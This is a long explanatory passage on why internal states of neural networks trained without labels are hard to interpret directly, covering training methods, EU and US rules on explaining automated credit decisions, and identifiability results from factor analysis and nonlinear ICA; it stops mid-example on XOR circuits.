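# Interpreting neural networks trained without labels: why no direct method exists and what research is needed

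## Networks trained without labels and what it would mean to read them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many weighted sums. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs suit some objective. Much of today's training uses no labels, which means that nobody supplies the right answer for each example. Image encoders, models of bank records and the language models underneath chat assistants all learn mainly from raw data. Between input and output, these networks compute long lists of numbers that nobody has labeled either. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers mean.

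Banks now use networks of this kind in credit decisions, and some laws require whoever makes such a decision to explain it. So it matters whether any method can read a network's internal state well enough for a regulator, a court or a refused applicant to rely on the result.

### Units, weights and activations

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in some numbers x1, …, xn, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

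a = φ(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b)

A common choice of φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. The list of activations at a layer is the network's representation of that input, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one axis per unit.

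Older, symbolic AI had no comparable problem. Demichelis (2024) points out in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that its operations applied to symbols that already meant something to people, such as "red" or "dog". A connectionist system might start from a colour code, but it mixes the numbers derived from that code with so many others that their link to the colour gradually weakens. In his example, nobody can know what the number 0.42 at neuron 456 means, and he concludes that it means nothing. That conclusion probably goes too far, since experiments can test whether a particular activation tracks something recognisable. But he is right that a trained network comes as a file of weights, with no explanation of what they mean.

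### Training with and without labels

In supervised training, each example pairs an input x with a label y, such as a customer's record with the word "defaulted". A loss function measures how far the network's output f(x) is from y, and the training procedure adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Labels are hard to get, even when raw data such as payment histories is already available. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), which presents a model for payment risk, points out that each new line of business has to accumulate its own labels and that they arrive late.

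Label-free training therefore builds its target out of the data. (Some authors reserve "unsupervised" for clustering and the like and call the methods below "self-supervised". The difference doesn't matter here, because in both cases no human supplies an answer.)

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f_e, which turns the input into a representation, and a decoder f_d, which reconstructs the input from that representation. Training lowers the reconstruction error ‖x − f_d(f_e(x))‖². To stop the network from just copying the input, designers make the representation smaller than the input, or corrupt the input and train the network to recover the clean version. After this pretraining, engineers typically keep the encoder and discard the decoder (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022, *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*). The remaining network outputs a representation that people cannot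 read.

Contrastive learning never rebuilds the input. It trains the network to tell a true match from false ones. In *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (2026), the network compresses a party's past transactions into a context vector and projects that vector forward, to a guess at the representation of what comes next. The loss then compares the guess with the true continuation and with continuations from elsewhere in the same batch of data. In its usual form the loss is

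−log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the guess and the true continuation and each s⁻ is the similarity to a false one. The loss falls when the truth outscores the decoys. Nothing in this procedure has a human meaning except the pairing itself. Only afterwards do the engineers freeze the encoder and train a separate classifier, with labels, to turn its output into a risk score.

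Language models are trained by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *TREASURE* (2025), a model from the card company Visa, applies the same idea to payments, predicting sixteen attributes of a customer's next transaction, including the merchant, the city and the amount. A related method hides parts of a record and trains the network to fill them in. According to *TRIDENT-Seq*, most large models of transactions use one of these two methods.

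Chat models are first trained without labels and then trained further. The AI company Anthropic says in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the techniques it used after pretraining included reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. Broadly, people or other models judge the network's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the better-rated answers more likely. Anthropic (2026) gives less detail about its newer Claude Opus 5.5, mentioning pretraining on large, diverse datasets and "substantial post-training". For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) describes a training corpus of more than 10 trillion text tokens that includes preference data for reinforcement learning. Preference judgements are loosely a kind of label, so a chat model is label-free only in its first stage. Anyone who finds an interesting internal state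 in a chat model therefore can't assume which stage produced it.

### What a label does for an explanation

Most explanation methods require someone to choose which output to explain. Attribution, for example, gives each input a score for its contribution to the chosen output. The score a_i(f_j, x) is the importance of input i for output j when the network f processes x.

When a network is trained with labels, it is easy to choose what to interpret. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of an idealised predictor for prostate cancer with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and the probability without it. A doctor can ask which inputs drove either probability, or which drove the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. If the predictor is replaced by an encoder with outputs h1 and h2, attribution scores can still be computed, but there is no principled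 reason to explain h1 rather than h2, and neither has a known meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the choice of what to interpret here "an important, yet unsolved problem". They propose avoiding it by scoring inputs against the whole representation at once.

An explanation needs a name for the model's output, whether or not the training data had labels. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins, 2019) applies explanation tools built for supervised classifiers to an anomaly detector that learns from unlabelled data. The detector is a one-class support vector machine, not a neural network. The tools still work because the detector classifies each input as an outlier or an inlier.

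Language models are a mixed case. Each output axis is named for a token, so one can ask which words in a prompt raised the probability of "denied", but the internal axes have no names. The same is true of the hidden layers in a network trained with labels, so the contrast with supervised training is one of degree. A supervised classifier has at least an output that people understand, while an encoder's output is itself a representation with unnamed axes. Attaching a labelled scorer to the encoder adds a named output, such as "risk of default". One can then try to explain that score, but the numbers in the underlying representation still have no names.

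### Early attempts to turn networks into rules

Researchers have wanted to read neural networks for over thirty years. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might not realise their potential without some capacity for explanation. Their field used two main strategies to convert trained networks into if-then rules. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a network and grew a decision tree that imitated its answers with high fidelity in their experiments. Decompositional methods translate individual units or layers into rules and then merge them. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, addressed the harder case of concepts spread over many units.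 Neither strategy works well on a modern encoder. Pedagogical methods need outputs that someone can name. *NN2Rules* (2022) notes that existing decompositional methods assume a single hidden layer whose units behave almost like on-off switches, and *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) notes that rules extracted from deep networks can become very complicated.

### Direct interpretation

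A decision tree that imitates a network may be useful, but it is a second model and can reach the same answers in a different way. This reference uses its own working term, *direct interpretation*, to distinguish reading the network from that kind of explanation. Direct interpretation means determining what internal states mean from the network itself, in a form that someone can check against the computation the network performed.

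Craven and Shavlik's tree falls outside the definition because they built it from the network's answers alone. A fluent paragraph about an internal state also falls outside it if no test on the network could show the paragraph to be false. The definition doesn't require a complete explanation, though. Demichelis quotes the inventors of LIME, a popular attribution method, as saying that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. He takes this as a reason to give up on full transparency. He may be right, but a partial reading can still be correct about the part it covers, and it would satisfy the definition if it passed checks.

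### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that a language model "has a feature for sentiment" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be worthless for another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, draws the most careful distinctions between these meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The survey's distinctions apply just as well to other methods.

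One possible claim is *recoverability*, meaning that the method found the hidden structure that was there. Researchers can test this directly only when they already know the structure, as in synthetic data. Natural language models have no agreed list of true features to compare with.

A claim of *semantic interpretability* is about the description of a feature. "This feature responds to positive sentiment" is a hypothesis that should predict when the feature will be active on text that nobody used to write the description. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Better evidence includes near misses, which would reveal a slightly wrong description, and a check that the description doesn't also fit neighbouring features.

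*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the claim that the model uses a feature in its computation. A feature can track sentiment perfectly even if no later computation uses it.

Finally, *behavioural utility* is success at a stated task, such as classifying reviews or steering the model towards a cheerful tone. Utility depends on the task. In the survey's example, language identity helps with controlling the language a model writes in but interferes with searching for documents by meaning across languages.

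Utility and mechanism are the pair people confuse most easily, because a successful edit looks like proof of a mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small counterexample, adapted from a 2024 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. Let the internal state have three coordinates, h1, h2 and h3, and let the output be h2 + h3. Input A produces the state (2, 0, 1) and the output 1, while input B produces the state (0, 0, 0) and the output 0. The inputs differ in h1, but h1 doesn't affect the output. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is zero for both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely from h3.

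Now an experimenter copies from A into B only the part of the state that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, matching A's. The edit leaves coordinate 3 unchanged. It changes the output by carrying a signal from a coordinate the model ignores into one that is normally dormant, a route the model doesn't otherwise use. The direction could still be mistaken for the mechanism, because it distinguishes the two inputs and editing it controls the output. The survey gives this as an example of what can go wrong, and doesn't claim that every trained sparse autoencoder fails in this way.

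Which claim matters depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants a fraud alarm may need only a claim about utility, but a person who asks why they were refused a loan is asking about the mechanism.

### A lender's encoder

Lenders already work with encoders trained without labels. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on business lending, lists pretrained transaction models at Revolut, Visa, Nubank and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of encoders trained at the banking company Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million user records. During pretraining, the researchers hid single tokens, whole events, or every value of a chosen field, and had the network reconstruct them. The smallest encoder represents a user's record as a list of 192 numbers, and the largest uses 1,024. For credit scoring, a linear model trained on labels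 can turn that list into a probability that the user defaults within twelve months.

Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative results, for commercial reasons. Their largest encoder raised one measure of how well a model picks out the rare defaulters by 130.2 per cent over a task-specific baseline, and a more general ranking measure by 12.4 per cent. Those figures come from a fine-tuned version in which labels also adjusted a small share of the encoder's parameters, so the encoder was not trained entirely without labels. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), from the Brazilian bank Nubank, reports a much smaller gain in default prediction, 1.25 per cent on its test measure, and says that such models have been deployed to more than 100 million users.

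A thousand unnamed numbers are too many to follow by hand, so a toy version will serve for the arguments ahead. A lender's encoder takes two inputs: x1, the number of overdrafts, and x2, income. Both are standardised, so that 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The encoder outputs two numbers:

h = (h1, h2) = (x1 + x2, x1)

A scorer, trained afterwards on labels, computes h1 − h2. An applicant one standard deviation above average on both inputs has x = (1, 1). The encoder turns this into h = (2, 1), and the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

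## What laws require an explanation of an automated decision to contain

If that lender refuses someone and she asks why, the explanation it must give her depends on where she lives. In the European Union, her main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the EU's AI Act will add to them. In the United States, the relevant rule is Regulation B, which covers credit. These laws regulate decisions and don't mention activations or features, and courts have had to work out how much a company must disclose about the system behind a decision.

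### What the GDPR says

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

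Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The articles don't call this an "explanation". That word appears in Recital 71, which says that safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A recital is introductory text that guides interpretation but doesn't create a duty by itself, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

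Even those who accepted some right to an explanation disagreed about its content. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that the Amsterdam court of appeal required disclosure only of aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the EU's top court, thought an explanation should also cover the reasons for the particular result. The difference matters to a refused applicant because, as Górski points out, income could carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decides her case.

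### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

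In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that last argument. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a low score. When a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. The agency therefore needs one of the three exceptions and must give the person information about the logic behind the score.

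The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing. The lender would owe one but couldn't give it, because lenders generally don't have the information.

### What an intelligible account looks like

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". However, the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

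An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h). When CK tried to enforce that decision, the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company had to hand over. His list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

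The Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and the result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex they are, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used. But the Court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

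It then said that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, as sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

This ruling is awkward for anyone who hopes the law will demand a full reading of a network, because sending an applicant a trace of every step by which an encoder and its scorer reached a refusal would fail the test. But the words "actually applied" also make it hard to defend a simple explanation that isn't true of the system. In CK's case, the Court said that if the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" result, the company would have to explain the difference. The Court did not specify how accurate a simplified explanation has to be, and accuracy is probably the hardest requirement to meet for a neural network. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the view that aggregate weights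 are enough, since they don't explain one person's result.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more, and Austrian law, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a country can't decide in advance which interest prevails. A company that believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see.

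The law can give the applicant a short account in plain language and let an authority or a judge see the details behind it. Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks. A technical reading of a network's internal state could be useless to the applicant but still be good evidence for an expert advising the judge.

### The AI Act and the 2026 postponement

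The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Two of the Act's provisions concern explanation, and they protect different people.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, read the Act's requirements as favouring transparency by design over explanations added afterwards. The wording of Article 13 is less strict, since a lender could interpret a default probability and use it sensibly without knowing about the encoder that helped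 to produce it.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so it still applies when a human signs off on the system's output.

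Most of these requirements aren't in force yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review; Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The postponed duties include those in Article 13.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, so postponing the high-risk chapter wouldn't necessarily delay it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that the right can't apply until the rules defining those systems do. It would be unwise to tell an applicant today that she can rely on it.

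The applicant may not need Article 86 if her loan is a consumer loan, because the article applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive does. Article 18(8) of the directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, including its logic and risks. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions require the decision to be based solely on it. Member states are due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. It protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help a company that applies for a business loan.

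For now, then, a refused applicant in the EU mostly depends on the GDPR and the two rulings.

### Specific reasons under US law

The US duty is narrower and more concrete. When a lender refuses credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

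The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender can pick the factors in its scoring system on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. This is easy with a traditional scorecard, where the factors have names like "length of employment".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published two circulars about less traditional models. In the first, from 2022, the bureau took the position that a lender must still give specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex to understand. It also warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In the second, from 2023, it said that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025,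 so lenders should check the status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons doesn't depend on either circular, because it is in the regulation and its commentary.

### Where an encoder enters the chain

Both EU rulings concern companies that turn personal data into a score. An encoder trained without labels outputs only a representation of the data, from which a separate scorer computes the score. It is clear who owes the explanation when one company trains both and makes the lending decision, but less clear when the encoder comes from outside that company.

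A supplier might send a lender 192 unnamed numbers for each applicant, and the lender might train its own scorer on them. The supplier hasn't estimated anyone's ability to repay, so it could argue that, unlike SCHUFA, it hasn't produced a decision. The lender has produced one, but it may know nothing about what the numbers mean. This looks a lot like the gap the Court of Justice was trying to close. None of the rulings mentioned above settles whether a representation can itself be a decision, though that seems unlikely if the lender's scorer estimates the ability to repay.

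Article 25 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This duty is also in the postponed chapter. It also can't get the provider a list of meanings from a supplier that trained its encoder without labels, because the supplier has no such list.

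The same lender would struggle to comply with Regulation B because the factors actually scored are the encoder's outputs, and nobody can use a reason like "your 37th number was too low." The lender has to trace the result accurately back through the encoder to a named factor, such as overdrafts or income.

### Five requirements

Taken together, the texts support the following list.

1. *The explanation is about this decision.* The Court of Justice states this, because the right covers the person's own result as well as the mechanism. Regulation B states it for credit refusals.
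2. *It is true of the process that the company used.* Both sources state this as well, the Court with "actually applied" and the US commentary with its insistence on the factors actually considered.
3. *The person can understand it.* The GDPR and the Court state this, and the Court adds that she must be able to tell which of her data the company used. For the US it is an inference from the demand for specific reasons.
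4. *It helps her to contest the decision.* According to the Court, this is the main purpose of the right in automated decisions. Regulation B gives no comparable right to contest a refusal, so in the US this is only an inference.
5. *Someone other than the company can check it.* This is an inference everywhere. The Vienna court asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify it, and the Court of Justice didn't make that a condition. But an explanation has to be true, and CK's experience shows how little that is worth if nobody can find out. The powers of courts and authorities to see protected information at least make checking possible.

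An applicant needs a concise account of the decision, but that account leaves out most of what an expert would want to test. A single document may therefore not let the applicant understand the decision and the expert check it.

### Does the law need internal mechanisms at all?

The best-known argument that it doesn't comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. For example, a lender could say that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered record x′ that makes this sum small:

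λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the person's real record, y′ is the result she wanted and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The program raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. The second term keeps the change small, so that the explanation doesn't just tell her that a much richer applicant would have got the loan.

Finding a counterfactual explanation doesn't require interpreting an internal state. In the toy lender, overdrafts feed into both of the encoder's outputs, but the score h1 − h2 reduces to x2, which is income. A counterfactual search would correctly report that only income could have changed the result, and an auditor could easily check this by running the model again on the altered record. The Court of Justice has since said that a very similar kind of explanation could be sufficient.

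That is a strong case, and counterfactuals may be enough for simple inputs. But a refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and whoever chooses the distance measure d influences which one the applicant hears. And if the record consists of thousands of card payments, the smallest change that reverses the decision might be to move three purchases to a different day, which could be true of the model but of no use to her.

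Górski rejects technical explanations for consumers on other grounds. He borrows a distinction between the context of discovery (how someone actually reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). We expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, but not to disclose which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. In his view, a bank should likewise supply the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions and a chain of reasoning, but it need not disclose the model's exact inner workings. The bank also can't justify its decision by citing only the score, just as a Polish court can't justify a judgment by saying that an expert decided it.

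Górski is probably right about what applicants can use, but a justification can be legally impeccable and have nothing to do with why the model refused someone. He suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, and he acknowledges that they may present false information as fact. The logical rules he proposes as a further safeguard could keep the text consistent with lending policy, but they wouldn't show that the policy drove the score. A lender that relied on such a text alone would risk failing the requirement that the explanation describe what the lender actually applied.

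*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) is more pessimistic about the right to an explanation. It argues that legal explanations presuppose causes that people can follow and norms that justify the outcome, and that most modern machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide either. It also argues that counterfactuals don't solve this problem, because showing which change would have flipped a statistical prediction doesn't make the prediction legitimate. Like Górski, the paper argues that explanations should be tied to justification. But Górski thinks a broad reading can rescue the right, whereas *An Uninterpretable Right* calls such rights reassuring but misleading, and treats explanations as an aid to auditing rather than a foundation for accountability.

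The truth of an explanation still matters despite this mismatch, because a court deciding whether a refusal was legitimate has to know what the refusal was based on. The court can often learn this by changing the model's inputs and watching how the score changes. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a model that Dutch tax authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud, which was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. Anyone with the model's outputs and the families' nationalities could have measured that disparity without examining the model's internals.

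Some legal questions are harder to answer with counterfactuals. Article 22(4) of the GDPR generally forbids automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law provides for it in the public interest. A lender might leave health out of its records but use an encoder that infers it from payments to pharmacies and clinics. An auditor could delete those payments and see the score change, but the change might come from the amount spent rather than from an inference about illness. To tell these apart, it would help to know whether some internal state tracks health and whether the scorer uses it, which a counterfactual about the applicant's income doesn't show.

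## Mathematical results on whether a network has one correct reading

An auditor who asks whether an encoder tracks applicants' health assumes that the question has one answer. If several incompatible readings of the same network pass the same tests, the lender and the applicant could each present a different one in court, and the judge would have no technical reason to prefer either. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available evidence fits only one value of it, up to harmless changes such as a change of units. Research on the meanings of a network's units, and more recently on the mechanism behind a behaviour, has found that the evidence mostly does not identify either without further assumptions.

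### Turning the lender's encoder by 45 degrees

The toy lender's applicant had the representation h = (2, 1) and a score of 1. The scorer's weights are (1, −1), so unit 1 contributed +2 and unit 2 contributed −1. Since h2 is the number of overdrafts, a natural reading is that her overdrafts lowered her score by one point.

Rotating both lists by 45 degrees replaces any pair (a, b) with ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The representation becomes (0.71, 2.12) and the weights become (1.41, 0). The score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 2.12 × 0, which is still 1, but the units now contribute +1 and 0. Rotating by 30 degrees instead would give contributions of +1.68 and −0.68.

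This works for every applicant because applying the same rotation R to w and h leaves their weighted sum unchanged: (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. The original and rotated lenders would produce the same score and counterfactuals for any given applicant. Training wouldn't favour either of them. An autoencoder's decoder can begin by undoing the rotation, which leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. A contrastive loss that measures similarity by such a weighted sum is also unchanged if both representations are rotated in the same way.

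In this case the algebra shows which reading is correct, since the score reduces to income and overdrafts don't affect it. The 45-degree axes happen to make this obvious because the first rotated unit is (h1 − h2)/√2 = x2/√2, which is pure income, and the scorer ignores the other one. With 192 units and a nonlinear encoder, nobody knows in advance which axes would make the correct reading obvious.

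The rotation argument applies only where the next step is a plain weighted sum, as it is between this encoder and its scorer. Where the function φ acts on each unit separately, the result depends on which axes the units lie along. Experiments on the network's actual units also have definite results, such as the score rising from 1 to 2 when h2 is set to zero. But the rotation argument leaves open whether h2 or some other direction in the same space is the right one to name.

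### Why more data doesn't settle the axes

Statisticians knew about this problem long before deep learning. Factor analysis tries to explain many measurements by a few hidden factors. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review the old result that the data cannot determine the rotation of these factors when the model is linear and the factors are Gaussian (follow a bell curve). Suppose overdrafts and income are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. A plot of the applicants' incomes against their overdrafts is then a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. "Income minus overdrafts" and "income plus overdrafts" are therefore also independent, and they describe the data just as well.

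With other distributions, it can be possible to tell the original factors from rotated ones. If both factors were spread evenly between two limits, the cloud would be a square, and turning it by 45 degrees would make a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners, the vertical coordinate has to be near zero, so the new coordinates aren't independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to look for axes along which the data separates into independent sources. In the linear case, it can find them if the sources aren't Gaussian.

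Encoders aren't linear, though, and independence is not enough to identify the sources when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the function that mixes the sources can be anything, there are infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct families of them. From any two measurements, one can build a new quantity that is independent of the first. For example, an applicant's income percentile among people with the same number of overdrafts is independent of overdrafts, because the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 within every such group. Overdrafts and this percentile would therefore pass as the two independent sources. But starting from income, or from any other measurement, would give a different pair that passes equally well.

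Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) extended this point to modern representation learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one real factor, such as an object's position in a picture, changes only one number in the representation. The paper proves that for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. One way to construct f is to convert each factor to its percentile, convert that to the matching point on a bell curve, rotate the resulting round cloud of points, and reverse the two conversions.

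The same pictures can therefore be generated from either z or f(z). A representation that is disentangled with respect to one is thoroughly mixed with respect to the other, and a method given only the pictures can't determine which one generated them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even an infinite amount of data would not help.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data might have a structure that favours the right answer. According to the same commentary, some models may naturally settle on z rather than f(z). To see whether this happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. They used six methods designed to produce disentangled representations, with six settings for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. A seed fixes the random choices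 made in training, such as the starting weights. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest.

Some of these models scored well for disentanglement, but every such score required the true factors, and measures that didn't, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good models. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings that had worked elsewhere. When only the seed changed, the chosen setting matched or beat a random model 80.7 per cent of the time. On a different data set with a different measure, it did so 54.9 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

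These were small models trained on simple images, so the percentages are weak evidence about a bank's encoder. But a bank would face the same selection problem. It might happen to have trained an encoder with one unit for income and another for overdrafts, but without labels for those factors, the bank would have no sure way to find out.

### What restores a single answer

The positive results all rely on something beyond the raw data. One approach restricts the mixing function. If the mixing is linear, non-Gaussian sources can be identified, as described above. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists a few nonlinear cases, including the post-nonlinear model, in which a linear mixture passes through a separate nonlinear function for each measurement. Two-dimensional mixtures that preserve angles are "almost identifiable". The paper calls the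 results in this direction "rather limited", and a credit history is unlikely to satisfy such conditions.

A more promising approach is to observe something extra about each example. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) uses an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of an observation or a class label. The sources must be independent once u is known, and their distribution must change enough as u changes. Under suitable assumptions of this kind, any invertible nonlinear mixture becomes identifiable.

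A linear version shows why this helps. Suppose overdrafts have variance 4 and income has variance 1 in December, and the reverse is true in June. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates whose covariance is half the difference between the variances, or +1.5 in December and −1.5 in June, so they are correlated in both months. With only the December data, someone could rescale the axes to make the cloud round again, and the ambiguity would return. No single rescaling makes both months' clouds round, so the two months together identify the original axes.

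Time can play this role. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA* (2020) dates the first identifiability results for nonlinear ICA to 2016. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Hyvärinen describes a 2017 method that relies on different assumptions about how the sources behave over time. Two separately corrupted measurements of the same sources can also be enough to identify them. The approach can produce readable results on real images. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA* reports extracting 22 meaningful variables from a collection of handwritten characters, some describing the whole character and others a part of it.

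The theorem is relevant to encoders trained on payments, since payments come in order and with dates. But its guarantee would hold only if the true sources were independent given the date, and sources such as income, illness and rent probably aren't. Training would also have to reach the solution that the theorem describes.

Even a completely successful method doesn't determine the sources uniquely. Linear ICA recovers them up to order and scale, so it can't distinguish income from minus three times income or determine which source comes first. The nonlinear results typically recover the sources up to order and a separate invertible function for each one, so the method might return the logarithm of income. An analyst can still use these results, but someone has to examine the recovered axis to work out that it represents income.

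These theorems also concern only recoverability, in the first section's sense, so they don't show whether a scorer uses the factors. The impossibility results have the same limit, because they concern what can be learned from data alone. An auditor may also have the weights, and these results don't address whether the weights determine the mechanism.

### Many circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A lender might use such a rule to flag a file when exactly one of two credit registers records a debt. There are several ways to compute XOR. One program could check whether at least one register records a debt and whether both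 do, then flag the file if the first is true and the second is false. Another could check whether only register A records a debt and whether only register B does, then flag the file if either is true.

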